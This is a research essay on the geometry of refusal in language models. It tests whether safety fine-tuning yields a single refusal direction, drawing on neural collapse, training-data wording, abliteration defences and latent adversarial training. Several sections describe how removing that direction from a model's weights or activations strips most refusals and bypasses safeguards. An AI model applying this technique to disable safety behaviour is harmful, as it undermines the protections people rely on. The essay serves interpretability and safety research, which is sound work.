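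Minder and colleagues ran 10,000 samples of unrelated web text through each model before and after fine-tuning and averaged the activation differences at each of the first five token positions. Some average difference always exists, but these revealed what the model had been trained on. One model had learned made-up facts about baking cakes. When they added its average difference to its activations during a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about a method for baking cakes. An AI agent with access to the average differences identified the broad purpose of the training for 91 percent of the models, while the best agent without access did so for 39 percent.

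Minder and colleagues suspect that the constant shift is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can reduce its error by representing cakes all the time. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned activations along the shift with the original model's. This made three models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two of those three better at predicting ordinary text.

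Low weight rank did not cause the traces. Most of the 33 models were fine-tuned with LoRA, but when Minder and colleagues retrained three models with full fine-tuning, the traces were slightly stronger. Data diversity had a much larger effect. Adding one unrelated document for every ten training documents weakened the traces substantially, and adding two for every training document made them nearly undetectable by one of the two measures. The researchers found no clear trace of this kind in three comparisons between base models and their released chat versions.

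A model trained only on refusals, like those of Xue and Mirzasoleiman, could therefore acquire a constant push toward refusing because every example ends in a refusal. Developers of released chat models mix refusals with other kinds of answers, which should weaken this push and reward the model for refusing only when a request is harmful. So a single direction found after refusal-only training is weak evidence about how released chat models acquired theirs.

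## Whether a refuse-or-comply objective favors one direction

Premise 3 combines two claims. The first, that a choice between refusing and complying needs only one coordinate, is almost trivially true. The second is that training finds a solution that uses only one coordinate. Results on deep linear networks and neural collapse make the second claim plausible, but under assumptions that safety fine-tuning mostly doesn't meet. Both claims also depend on the objective having only two options.

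### Why a two-way choice needs one number

Suppose a network ends in a vector h and has to choose between refusing and complying. The standard way to turn h into a probability is

P(refuse) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = w·h + b

Only the part of h along w affects z, and therefore the probability, so the last step uses one direction however wide the network is. A language model has no "refuse" output, but its choice between two tokens also depends on one direction. The log-odds of "Sorry" over "Sure" depend only on the part of h along the difference between the two tokens' output vectors.

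Earlier layers don't have this restriction. They could detect fraud along one direction and malware along another, and combine the two only at the end. Removing either direction in a middle layer would then stop only some refusals. Researchers often find refusal directions well before the end of the network (Joad and colleagues found them at layer 20 of 42 in Gemma 2 9B), so premise 3 needs a reason for the signals to merge early.

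A refuse-or-comply objective also allows a model to have more than one refusal direction. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) aims to give a model several, any of which can enforce refusal when the others are suppressed. The method finds a refusal direction and then trains the model to refuse without it. So one direction is the minimum for this task, and something about training has to explain why models end up near it.

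### Deep linear networks

Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks*, proved that training can have this effect. A deep linear network multiplies its input by one weight matrix after another, with nothing in between:

f(x) = W_L … W₂W₁x

Their network has a single output, whose sign determines which of two classes the input is assigned to. They showed that during training each weight matrix approaches rank one relative to its overall magnitude, so each layer comes to respond mainly to one input direction and to produce output mainly along one direction. The output direction of each layer also aligns with the input direction of the next.

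The reason starts at the output. The last matrix has only one row, because the network has only one output, so its rank is one from the beginning. For any two neighboring layers, the quantity

Wₖ₊₁ᵀWₖ₊₁ − WₖWₖᵀ

stays constant throughout training (exactly so if the training steps are infinitely small). The weights grow without limit, so this constant difference eventually becomes negligible. Each layer then has to match the one above it, and rank one spreads from the output back to the first layer.

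Their proof also shows how far along this process is at any point. In each matrix, the energy outside the strongest piece never exceeds a constant D, which depends only on the initial weights. Dividing by the energy of the strongest piece gives a limit on the stable rank:

stable rank ≤ 1 + D/σ₁²

If D is 100, the limit is 2 when the largest singular value is 10, and 1.01 when it is 100.

The theorem assumes a linear network with one output, two classes that a flat boundary can separate, a loss that keeps falling toward zero without reaching it, and training that continues forever. The logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−z)), meets the condition on the loss, but safety fine-tuning of a transformer fails most of the other conditions. The network is nonlinear, and it has an output for each of tens of thousands of tokens, so its last matrix has many rows instead of one. D is also likely to be large, because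 pretraining gives the model large weights and fine-tuning changes them by perhaps 10 percent. The largest singular value therefore hardly grows, and the bound on stable rank stays loose.

The theorem is also about the whole weight matrix, while premise 1 is about the update. Ji and Telgarsky found a weaker form of the effect in a nonlinear network, the image classifier AlexNet, but they trained it from scratch. The result is best read as a tendency that has little time to develop during a short fine-tune.

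### Neural collapse

The other result comes from experiments. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 image classifiers on seven datasets. They made 300 to 350 passes through the data, continuing long after the networks had stopped making errors on it. Two things happened in the last layer:

- The activations for each class gathered around the average for that class.
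- The class averages, measured from their common center, became equal in length and spread as far apart as possible. With K classes, the cosine between any two approached −1/(K − 1).

This pattern is called neural collapse. With three classes, the cosine between any two class averages is −1/2, so the averages form an equilateral triangle in a plane. With two classes, the cosine is −1, so the averages sit at opposite ends of a line. In general, the averages of K classes span K − 1 dimensions.

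With two classes, however, the second finding is automatic, because any two averages lie on a line. Only the first finding makes a real prediction about refusal, namely that all refused requests should have nearly the same activation, whatever their topic. All seven datasets had at least ten classes, so even this prediction requires extrapolating to two.

Neural collapse also has to reach the middle layers. In *Feature learning in deep classifiers through Intermediate Neural Collapse*, Rangamani, Lindegaard and colleagues (2023) counted a layer as collapsed if differences within classes made up less than about 20 percent of the variance. In image classifiers that collapsed at the last layer, they found that all layers from some earlier point onward met this standard. In two of their three network types, the weight matrices in the collapsed layers had one large singular value per class, all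 nearly equal and much larger than the rest. Two classes, refuse and comply, would presumably give each matrix two strong directions, making it low rank but not rank one.

Some evidence from chat models counts against full collapse. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared requests that a model should refuse because it lacks knowledge with requests that it should refuse for safety reasons, using six models and 213 matched sets of prompts. At every layer, activations for the two kinds of refusal were less similar to each other than activations for the matched control prompts were. If "refuse" were one collapsed class, the refusal activations should have been more similar. However, training may have treated the two kinds as separate classes, so safety refusals could still have collapsed among themselves.

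Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, list four conditions under which researchers normally expect neural collapse, and point out that language-model pretraining meets none of them. A refuse-or-comply decision does somewhat better, if those are the only two classes:

| Condition | Predicting the next token | Refusing or complying |
|---|---|---|
| Few classes | No, there are tens of thousands of tokens | Yes, two |
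| Equally common classes | No | Depends on the dataset |
| One right answer per input | No, the same text can continue in many ways | Mostly, except for borderline requests |
| Training far past zero error | No | Rarely |

The last condition is the most doubtful. Xue and Mirzasoleiman fine-tuned for five passes through the data, while Papyan and colleagues used hundreds. A model may learn a stock refusal almost perfectly in five passes, so some collapse is still possible. Wu and Papyan found that signs of collapse in small language models increased with size and training, even though the conditions did not hold.

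### What the loss scores

The comparison with a two-class problem assumes that training has two classes. Yet none of the three losses that Jain and colleagues write out for supervised training, DPO and unlearning contains a label for refusal. Supervised training scores every token of the example answer. DPO minimizes

ln(1 + e^(−βm))

where β is a constant and m measures how much training has raised the log-probability of the better answer compared with that of the worse one. This is the logistic loss from Ji and Telgarsky's theorem, but m compares two whole texts, whereas their z is the output of a single unit. The two texts may differ in tone, length and accuracy as well as in whether they refuse.

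Whether the objective is binary depends on the example answers. If every harmful request is paired with the same stock refusal, the objective is close to binary. But even ordinary chat models do more than refuse or comply. In *ALTSTEER*, Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B offered a constructive alternative in response to 24.5 percent of harmful requests and Qwen2.5 7B in response to 89.8 percent, usually together with a refusal.

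### Safe completions

OpenAI has moved away from the binary rule. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI traditionally trained the models in ChatGPT either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on the user's apparent intent. This made the models sensitive to wording. OpenAI's o3 model answered in full when asked in neutral terms for the electrical details of igniting a pyrotechnic charge, but it refused when the request for the same details began with "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance."

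The new method, safe-completion training, judges the answer instead of the request. In a first, supervised stage, the model learns to choose between three kinds of response: a direct answer, general guidance that leaves out dangerous details, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, each answer gets a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

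reward = h × s

An answer can be helpful by doing what the user asked or by offering a safe alternative. Some invented scores for a question with both legitimate and harmful uses show the effect:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operational detail | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General guidance only | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

The best answer here is neither full compliance nor a bare refusal.

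OpenAI used this training in GPT-5. Yuan and colleagues also compared two smaller models that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers rated 90 percent of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87 percent for the refusal-trained model. The reviewers found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and less helpful in 30 percent. Yuan and colleagues note that Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet describes a similar preference for answers that are within policy and more helpful.

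Three kinds of response may need only one direction, running from full answers to refusals, with two cutoffs. For example, a model might answer fully when some internal number is below 1, give general guidance between 1 and 2, and refuse above 2. Neural collapse predicts two dimensions for three classes only when training treats them as unrelated labels, and these three have a natural order.

No one seems to have published measurements of refusal directions in a model trained on safe completions. Yuan and colleagues report only behavioral results, and outside researchers can't examine GPT-5's activations because its weights aren't public.

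Kwon and colleagues' experiments on ordinary chat models are the nearest substitute. They computed a refusal direction from harmful requests that the model refused and others that it answered. They computed a second direction by comparing activations under two system prompts, one asking the model to explain its refusal and offer a safe alternative, and the other asking for a bare refusal. They then removed any overlap with the first direction from the second direction. The table shows the average results over four sets of harmful requests when they added the two directions at different strengths in Llama 3.1 8B.

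| Refusal strength | Alternative strength | Refused | Offered an alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 78.1% | 72.1% |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 83.9% | 74.6% |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 85.4% | 73.0% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 86.1% | 32.8% |

Strengthening the refusal direction increased refusals and hardly affected alternatives. Strengthening the other direction from 0.5 to 1.0 more than doubled the alternatives and slightly reduced refusals. Two perpendicular directions therefore control two aspects of the response fairly separately. But the second direction mainly affects what comes with a refusal, so a defender of premise 3 can still say that the decision to refuse uses only one direction. The separation is also imperfect, since 18 percent of the responses with an alternative were unsafe at the settings in the second row, up from 8.6 percent without steering.

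### Do the first few tokens settle the matter?

Another reply is that training is binary in effect, because the first token or first few tokens largely determine whether the model refuses or complies, however much the rest of the text varies. A model that has written "I'm sorry, but" will almost always go on to refuse, and one that has written "Sure, here is" will usually go on to comply.

The main evidence for this comes from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), by Xiangyu Qi, Ashwinee Panda and colleagues. They found that safety training changes a model's token probabilities mostly at the start of its answer, and called this shallow safety alignment. Even base models tended to continue with a refusal when the answer began with one. Safety training might therefore need to do little more than make that opening likely after a harmful request.

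This would also help explain why researchers find a single direction, because they usually measure it just before the answer starts, where the choice is closest to binary. But if the opening carries most of the training signal, the variety of openings should matter too, as Labunets found in OLMo 2 1B.

Later work has looked for shallow alignment inside the network. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, cite studies that traced safety behavior to about 50 attention heads in Llama models, to 5 percent of neurons, and even to a single neuron whose manipulation can bypass a model's safeguards. A small number of components does not imply a small number of directions, because 50 attention heads can write in many. The single-neuron result is closer to what premise 3 predicts, since a neuron in an MLP layer writes along one fixed direction.

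The reply is weaker for reasoning models. In OpenAI's published example, o3's reasoning about the pyrotechnic request starts with the subject, moves to the policy, and only then reaches a refusal, so its first tokens don't determine the outcome. GPT-5's answer to the neutrally worded version opens with "Sorry," but continues with safety standards and offers of other help, so the opening determines only part of the response.

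Nguyen and colleagues tested whether reasoning changes how refusal works internally. They trained each of three base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B) in three ways: on plain answers, on answers preceded by written reasoning about safety, and on preference pairs. They then computed a refusal direction for each resulting model.

Within each family, the directions from the plain-answer and preference-trained models were more similar to each other than to the direction from the reasoning-trained model. In the Llama and Qwen versions of the first two models, the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts were furthest apart, relative to activation size, in roughly layers 22 to 30. In the reasoning-trained models, the gap grew gradually through the network without a sharp peak. This would be expected if a model that reasons first has less need to decide whether to refuse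 before it starts writing, but other differences in the training text could also explain it. The preference runs also used a different set of prompts. Because the experiment used only one difference-in-means direction per model, it can't show whether reasoning-trained models use more directions.

### A test that counts directions

To test premise 3 directly, researchers could train copies of one base model on the same requests, but with two, three, four or five types of response. The types should not form a scale, as "more detail" and "less detail" do. Suitable types would include full answers, refusals, clarifying questions and referrals to a human expert. The researchers would then look for the smallest set of directions whose removal leaves the model unable to choose between the types, and check that adding those directions brings each type back. Counting the dimensions of the average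 activations would not be enough, because the model might not use all of those dimensions.

If one-dimensional refusal comes from having two options, the number of controlling directions should rise with the number of types, to about K − 1. If it stays at one, the cause lies elsewhere, perhaps in a direction that pretraining had already supplied. Two variations would separate other explanations:

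- Give several types the same opening words. If the first tokens matter most, the number of directions should follow the number of openings.
- Repeat the training with rank-one LoRA and with no limit on rank. If low rank matters in its own right, the LoRA models should use fewer directions for the same number of types.

Nobody seems to have run this test. Joad and colleagues came closest when they studied 11 kinds of request in finished chat models. They built their test sets so that the unmodified models declined half of the requests that called for refusal. With the safety direction removed, the models still declined roughly 30 to 50 percent of requests that were incomplete, beyond their abilities or addressed to them as if they were people, so most of those refusals remained.

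Joad and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, networks that split an activation into many separate features. They found a core of features common to the different kinds of refusal and others specific to particular kinds. The models thus appear to have more than one controlling direction when there is more than one reason to refuse, plus a shared part that would not exist if each kind of refusal were simply a separate class. Joad and colleagues did not train the models, so they could not check whether the number of directions depends on the number of response types in the training data.

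## How the wording of training refusals shapes the refusal direction

Premise 4 is that the particular safety data makes no difference. Arditi and colleagues found a controlling direction in models from several developers, which seems to support the premise. But the developers' datasets may have shared a relevant feature, possibly the way refusals begin.

*From Threat to Tool* (2025) lists the most common openings in three model families' safe responses to 2,000 harmful prompts. Llama often began with "I can't," Qwen with "I'm sorry" and Mistral with "It's important to note." Four sentences that start with "I can't," such as "I can't fulfill that request," account for 768 of Llama's responses. The Llama and Qwen openings normally share the first token, "I," because tokenizers tend to split "I'm" after the "I."

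If Labunets is right that repeated wording in training refusals concentrates refusal in a few directions, a model trained on more varied refusals should depend less on any single direction. The argument starts from how training changes the activation just before the answer begins, which is also where researchers usually measure the refusal direction.

### Why identical openings push the same way

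Let h be the last layer's activation at that position. The model gives each token k in its vocabulary a score wₖ·h + bₖ, where wₖ is the token's output vector, and converts the scores into probabilities pₖ. If the training refusal begins with token r, the loss for that token is

−log p_r = −(w_r·h + b_r) + log Σ exp(wₖ·h + bₖ)

Differentiating with respect to h gives the gradient

g = −w_r + Wp

where Wp = Σ pₖwₖ is the average output vector, weighted by the model's current probabilities. Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes h toward w_r and away from whatever the model currently predicts.

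Suppose three tokens have perpendicular output vectors: (1, 0, 0) for "I," (0, 1, 0) for "Sure" and (0, 0, 1) for "Here." Suppose also that the training refusals for three harmful prompts all begin with "I."

| Prompt | Current prediction | Push on the activation |
|---|---|---|
| A | "Sure" 0.9, "I" 0.1 | (0.9, −0.9, 0) |
| B | "Sure" 0.5, "I" 0.5 | (0.5, −0.5, 0) |
| C | "Here" 0.9, "I" 0.1 | (0.9, 0, −0.9) |

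The pushes for A and B have the same direction. C's push shares only the part toward "I," and its cosine similarity to each of the other two is 0.5. A repeated opening therefore gives the pushes a common component, but they are parallel only if the model's current predictions are also similar.

To measure the variety of openings in a whole dataset, Labunets uses a matrix E with one row per refusal and one column per vocabulary token. Each row has a 1 in the column of the refusal's first token and zeros elsewhere. No row has two 1s, so the columns are perpendicular, and each singular value is the square root of the number of refusals that begin with that token. The total energy is the number of refusals, N, and the strongest piece has an energy equal to the count of the most common token. The stable rank is therefore

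N / (count of the most common first token)

With 80 refusals, this gives:

- 80/80 = 1 if they all begin with the same token
- 80/50 = 1.6 if three tokens begin 50, 20 and 10 of them
- 80/5 = 16 if sixteen tokens begin five each

The stable rank depends only on the share of refusals that begin with the most common opening token. If 50 refusals begin with "I" and the other 30 each begin with a different token, the stable rank is still 1.6. Adding a few unusual refusals to a repetitive dataset would hardly change it.

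The gradients for all the examples form the matrix (P − E)Wᵀ, where each row of P contains the model's predictions for one prompt. P and W can both weaken the effect of varied openings. If the model predicts much the same thing for every prompt, P adds a shared direction to all the gradients, however varied the targets are. If different tokens have similar output vectors in W, they make similar contributions to the gradients.

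This derivation suggests why training might shift harmful prompts' activations along one common direction u, which the low-rank argument assumed without giving a reason. If every refusal begins the same way, the training targets can produce a common direction even if the weight update doesn't have low rank.

### Carrying the result back to middle layers

The derivation applies to the last layer, but the refusal direction usually works best in middle layers. In OLMo 2 1B Instruct, the 16-layer model that Labunets studied, directions from layers 7 to 10 controlled refusal best.

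Backpropagation carries a gradient to the previous layer by multiplying it by J, the matrix that describes how a layer responds to small changes in its input. Labunets shows that if J is the same for every prompt, each step raises or lowers the gradients' stable rank by at most a factor of κ². Here κ is J's condition number, the most J stretches any direction divided by the least.

This bound quickly becomes useless as layers are added. If κ is 2, one layer can change the stable rank by a factor of 4, and eight layers by a factor of about 65,000. J also differs between prompts. Labunets acknowledges both problems and therefore measures how the stable rank changes.

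The first test did not change the model's weights. It used 80 harmful prompts that the model already refused with an answer beginning with "I," and paired them with target refusals drawn from a pool of 1 to 16 phrases, each with a different first token. As the pool grew, the stable rank of the gradients rose at every layer examined. The rise soon leveled off at the last layer, where the predictions P stayed the same, but at layer 7 the stable rank was 1.9 to 2.5 times its value at layer 15.

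A single linear map only partly reproduced the relation between those two layers. The best map with 20 directions left about 35 percent of the energy in the layer 7 gradients unexplained, even on the examples used to fit it. So variety in the openings reaches the middle layers, but the theorem explains this only in an idealized case.

Training changes weights, and activations change only as a result, so using the gradient on an activation is a second approximation. That gradient is the direction that would lower the loss fastest if the activation could move freely. To measure the actual change, Labunets took one very small training step on a single example, recorded how that example's activation moved, restored the weights, and repeated this for the next example. This measurement leaves out how examples affect each other and how the effects of many steps accumulate.

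### Do training steps move activations along the refusal direction?

Labunets compared these activation changes with the refusal direction on seven sets of 60 prompts. For each harmful prompt, Labunets subtracted the average harmless activation from the prompt's activation, and the average of these differences is the refusal direction. At layers 7 and 15, both the differences and the changes from training steps had stable ranks of about 1 to 3, out of a possible 60.

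At layer 7, the strongest axis of the training changes had an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.56 with the refusal direction. Two random directions in 2,048 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the two are related. But at a similarity of 0.56, only about 31 percent of the axis's squared length lies along the refusal direction.

Training toward refusals moved activations one way along the refusal direction, while training toward compliant answers or random English words moved them the other way. At layer 7, the smaller directions' overlap with the corresponding directions in the harmful activations depended more on the prompts than on whether the target was a refusal.

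All of these steps started from the finished Instruct model, which already had a working refusal direction. In such a model, a step that makes a refusal more likely should move activations along the direction that controls refusal. The match shows that further refusal training would reinforce the existing direction, but it is only weak evidence that refusal training created it.

A low stable rank also has a less interesting explanation here. If every harmful activation differs from the harmless average by the same vector μ plus some individual scatter, the stable rank is roughly

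1 + (scatter energy per prompt) / ‖μ‖²

as long as the scatter is perpendicular to μ and spread over many directions. If the scatter energy is half of ‖μ‖², the stable rank is 1.5. Halving ‖μ‖² would raise it to 2 without creating any new refusal directions. A rise in stable rank can therefore mean that the average shift has become weaker, so the removal test is needed as well.

### Varying the openings

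Labunets first ran the removal test on the unmodified Instruct model, using nine sets of 80 harmful prompts. The sets varied in how many distinct first tokens, from 1 to 16, appeared in the dataset's own refusals to those prompts. In sets with more first tokens, the harmful activations had a higher stable rank, and removing the direction caused a smaller increase in harmful answers, though the effect on refusals was slight.

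This is weak evidence about training, because the model was the same throughout and its own refusals varied much less than those in the dataset. Prompts that receive different openings probably also differ in topic and style, which could explain the higher stable rank.

The fine-tuning experiment is a better test because the prompts stayed the same and only the refusals changed. Labunets trained separate copies of OLMo 2 1B Instruct to refuse 40 ordinary chemistry questions. The copies learned 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings, each used about equally often. With 16 openings for 40 prompts, at least one opening has to appear three times, so the stable rank of the first-token matrix can't exceed 40/3, or 13.3.

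Because the copies learned at different speeds, Labunets compared them at the first checkpoint where each refused at least 60 percent of the questions. Copies trained with more openings had a higher stable rank, especially in the middle and late layers, and removing the refusal direction ended fewer of their refusals. In a separate comparison over the course of training, removal lowered the refusal rate by at most 55 percentage points with eight openings and 37.5 points with sixteen.

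This is the most direct evidence against premise 4. The questions, the model and the decision to refuse were the same in every run, yet the wording of the answers changed how much control one direction had. Varied wording weakened one-dimensional refusal but didn't eliminate it, since the refusal direction kept a good deal of control even with sixteen openings.

Removing the refusal direction had its largest effect for a short period around the time refusals became common, then less effect as training continued. If ordinary safety training followed the same pattern, fully trained models would depend less on one direction, but released models still depend on it heavily. The short fine-tuning runs may therefore be a poor model of how released chat models learn to refuse.

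There are other reasons for caution:

- The experiments cover one small model and only English text. The questions in the fine-tuning runs were harmless, and the model already knew how to refuse.
- The analysis considers only the first token of each answer. Later tokens may add other directions.
- The derivation covers supervised training but not preference training or reinforcement learning. In DPO, the openings of the rejected answers would matter as well.
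- Labunets computed each direction from the same prompts used to test its removal. This makes removal look as effective as possible, and leaves open whether the direction would work on new prompts.

Earlier work also suggests that the refusal direction does more than make a particular first word more likely. Even after the direction was removed, Llama 3 8B could repeat a stock refusal when asked to. Joad and colleagues found that directions associated with differently worded refusals had similar effects on refusal rates. Repeated openings might still help to concentrate refusal in one direction.

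### Which base model?

Labunets also compared the released OLMo 2 1B models from successive stages of training: base, supervised, DPO, reinforcement learning and the final Instruct model. On 60 harmful prompts, the base model rarely refused, and removing its difference-in-means direction had almost no effect. The later models refused nearly every prompt. Removing the direction reduced refusals in the supervised model, and much more in the models after it. The directions in all four later models were very similar.

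This looks like evidence that supervised training created the refusal direction and that later stages preserved it. Showing that supervised training created it requires comparing the supervised model with the base model it was trained from. Altaf found that it was not trained from the default version of the base release. It almost certainly came from the checkpoint on a separate branch, whose weights have a cosine similarity of 0.995 with those of the supervised model.

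Labunets names the base repository but gives no branch or version. Loading a model by that name alone gives the default version, so the comparison probably used the wrong base model. If it did, the base model's direction can't be compared with the later ones, because there is no reason to expect two networks with separate starting points to use the same coordinates for the same thing.

The later stages are unaffected. Altaf confirmed that they descend from one another, so the refusal direction seems to have stayed nearly the same from supervised training onward. The fine-tuning experiment is also unaffected, because it started from the Instruct model.

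Even with the right base model, the removal test couldn't show that the direction was new, because a base model hardly ever refuses, so removal has few refusals to prevent. A base model could have a direction that can cause refusal but that ordinary prompts don't activate. Labunets also says that the result doesn't rule out other refusal mechanisms in the base model.

### Longer refusals

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suspected that short, formulaic refusals concentrate refusal in one place. ("Abliteration" is the permanent removal of a refusal direction from a model's weights.) They therefore trained three chat models on 4,289 harmful prompts with "extended refusals," which give a neutral overview of the topic, then decline, and then explain why. The training data also included 5,711 harmless requests with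 helpful answers.

With the refusal direction removed, the original models refused 14 to 21 percent of 550 harmful questions, while the retrained models refused 91 to 97 percent. The models had 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and the effect was much larger than the one Labunets found.

The result counts against premise 4 only if the wording of the refusals caused it. The comparison models were the original chat models, which had no further training, so the additional safety training could have helped regardless of how the refusals were worded. A fairer comparison would be with a second copy of each model, trained on the same prompts but with short refusals.

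Abu Shairah and colleagues also did not measure how many directions the retrained models use. They measured the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts, and suggest that the retrained models keep refusing because removing the refusal direction reduces this distance less. In Llama 2 7B, however, the distance after removal was smaller in the retrained model (61) than in the original (83), even though the retrained model refused far more often.

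The structure of the new answers suggests another explanation. An extended refusal declines only after a paragraph of description, so the model may not need to determine whether to refuse before it starts writing, much like a model that reasons first. A direction measured in the prompt could then lose much of its control over refusal even if the later decision still depended on a single direction.

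The scoring may also exaggerate the result. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, point out that a single harm score gives a model credit for evasive or incoherent answers, and that the extended-refusal models were given only one kind of test. Abu Shairah and colleagues did measure coherence. After removal, it stayed at 100 percent in the original models and fell to 89 percent in the retrained Llama model, a drop too small to explain the difference in refusals.

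### Refusals without a stock opening

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, provide the control that the extended-refusal study lacked. They trained base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples, and varied only the form of the safety answers. A typical answer gave a stock refusal statement, then a reason. Other versions replaced or omitted the statement.

The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. XSTest-Safe contains harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as where to shoot a good photo, so a higher rate is better. AdvBench contains harmful requests.

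| Form of the safety answers | XSTest-Safe questions answered | AdvBench requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reason | 39% | 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reason | 44% | 2% |
| One of 15 refusal statements, then reason | 55% | 2% |
| Reason only | 71% | 2% |

The form of the answers changed which harmless questions the model refused, but not its behavior on AdvBench. On a second set of harmful prompts, though, leaving out the refusal statement raised compliance from 2 to 6 percent. Length doesn't explain the pattern, because reasons cut to a single sentence were about as long as the bare refusal statements but led to far fewer false refusals.

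The "Thank you for asking!" result fits Labunets' account well. The phrase has nothing to do with refusing, but it became a signal for safety answers because every one of them began with it. Varying the refusal statement helped, as the account would predict, but less than omitting it did.

Another experiment by Kim and Kim shows that the opening also affects what triggers a refusal. They added a refusal statement only to the roughly 51 training answers whose prompts contained a particular word, such as "shoot." The resulting model answered 72 percent of harmless questions containing "shoot," compared with 88 percent for the model trained only on reasons. Its answer rate changed little for questions about drugs, killing and stealing, but also fell for questions about money. If refusal is described as a detector joined to a push, a stock opening seems to make the detector more sensitive to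 individual words, as well as giving the push a fixed target.

Kim and Kim found the same pattern in four model families, which makes their behavioral result more general than Labunets'. But they did not compute a refusal direction, so nobody knows whether refusal is less one-dimensional in the models trained only on reasons. Measuring this would be a simple and valuable test of premise 4, because these models were trained from base models on realistic safety data.

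### Changing the training method

The training method can also affect the geometry of refusal. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) compares the released Llama 2 7B chat model with two versions that had further adversarial training, in which the model has to behave well while an adversary perturbs its internal values. The adversary perturbed the input embeddings (the vectors that represent the input tokens) in one version and the residual stream at the fourth layer in the other. The second method is called latent adversarial training.

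The researchers paired 100 harmful prompts with 100 harmless ones, took the difference in activations for each pair, and split these differences into components. They then removed each model's own refusal direction and measured how often the model still refused.

| | Released chat model | Embedding version | Latent version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance in first component | 49% | 44% | 54% |
| Variance in second component | 5% | 5% | 20% |
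| Refusals after removal | 20% | 38% | 17% |

The first two components of the latent version held about three-quarters of the variance, although Abbas and colleagues had expected this version to spread refusal over more directions. If these percentages are shares of energy, the stable ranks are about 2.0, 2.3 and 1.9, and the model with the highest stable rank also kept the most refusals after removal. This agrees with Labunets' results, but the comparison covers only three models, and the difference between 20 and 17 percent is within the margin of error.

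These results are mixed for premise 4. The training method changed the size of the second component and how much one direction controlled refusal. But in all three models, one component was by far the largest, and removing one direction ended most refusals. The direction from the latent version was also the most effective in all three, so further training had not given each model an unrelated refusal mechanism.

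Nguyen and colleagues also found that their three training methods moved the refusal direction away from the base model's, and that the resulting directions differed from one another. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions from plain-answer and preference training still had a cosine similarity of 0.72 to 0.8 in the late layers, which means much of the direction stayed the same.

This weakens premise 4 as a claim about which direction a model acquires, but not as a claim about how many it uses. It is also unclear how much of the divergence comes from the training method, because Nguyen and colleagues used the same random seed throughout. Repeat runs with different seeds might have produced somewhat different directions even with the same method.

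### Training before the safety data

The effects of safety data may depend on what the model learned beforehand. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a partly pretrained OLMo 2 1B and trained each on 500 million more tokens of a different kind of text, such as web pages, mathematics or discussions of unsafe answers. All six then had the same supervised training, which included refusals, and ended up with refusal rates within about one percentage point of each other.

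The same DPO training on general preferences then lowered the refusal rate by 32 points in the copy with extra web text but by only 24 points in the copy with extra safety text. The safety text helped only if it came last in pretraining. Two models can therefore learn from the same refusals, refuse equally often, and still differ in how much later training reduces their refusals.

Lu and colleagues measured only refusal rates, so it is unclear whether the difference involves the refusal direction. The difference also nearly disappeared when the added text was only a few hundredths of a percent of earlier pretraining. A developer would probably need a larger share of safety text to see the same effect in a model trained on trillions of tokens.

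## Whether simplicity alone predicts the same result in every model

The low-rank argument concludes that independently trained models each acquire a single refusal direction. Two models could each have one direction and still refuse for different reasons, so there are two kinds of agreement to test:

- Convergence in form means that each model ends up with one direction that passes the removal and addition tests.
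- Convergence in content means that the directions of different models represent the same thing, so that a suitable map between two models carries one direction onto the other.

Simplicity bias predicts at most that models will converge on the same form of solution. It favors solutions that use few directions, but it doesn't determine which directions those are. Low rank has the same limitation, because rank is only the number of directions.

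### Why simplicity leaves the content open

Suppose two base models both represent danger and illegality, but with different strengths. In the training data, harmful requests are both dangerous and illegal, and harmless requests are neither. Each activation has two numbers, the first for danger and the second for illegality:

| | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | (3, 1) | (−3, −1) |
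| Model B | (1, 3) | (−1, −3) |

Each model learns a vector w and refuses whenever w·h is above zero. If w starts at zero, every training step moves it along (3, 1) in model A and along (1, 3) in model B. Each model ends up with a single refusal direction, but the two directions differ.

Now suppose a user makes a request that is dangerous but legal. In model A its activation is (3, −1) and the score is proportional to 3 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 8, so the model refuses. In model B its activation is (1, −3) and the score is proportional to 1 × 1 − 3 × 3 = −8, so the model complies. Refusal is one-dimensional in both models, but they respond differently to the same request.

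How easy a feature is to use in training depends on how strongly the base model already represents it. If training selects the easiest feature, it might select the same one in every model, but the prediction of which feature that is would come from pretraining, not from simplicity alone.

Convergence in content is also harder to measure than convergence in form. Rotating all of a model's activations by a matrix Q and adjusting its weights to compensate leaves its outputs unchanged but turns the refusal direction r into Qr. The cosine similarity between the refusal directions of separately trained models therefore means little, and it is undefined when their residual streams have different widths.

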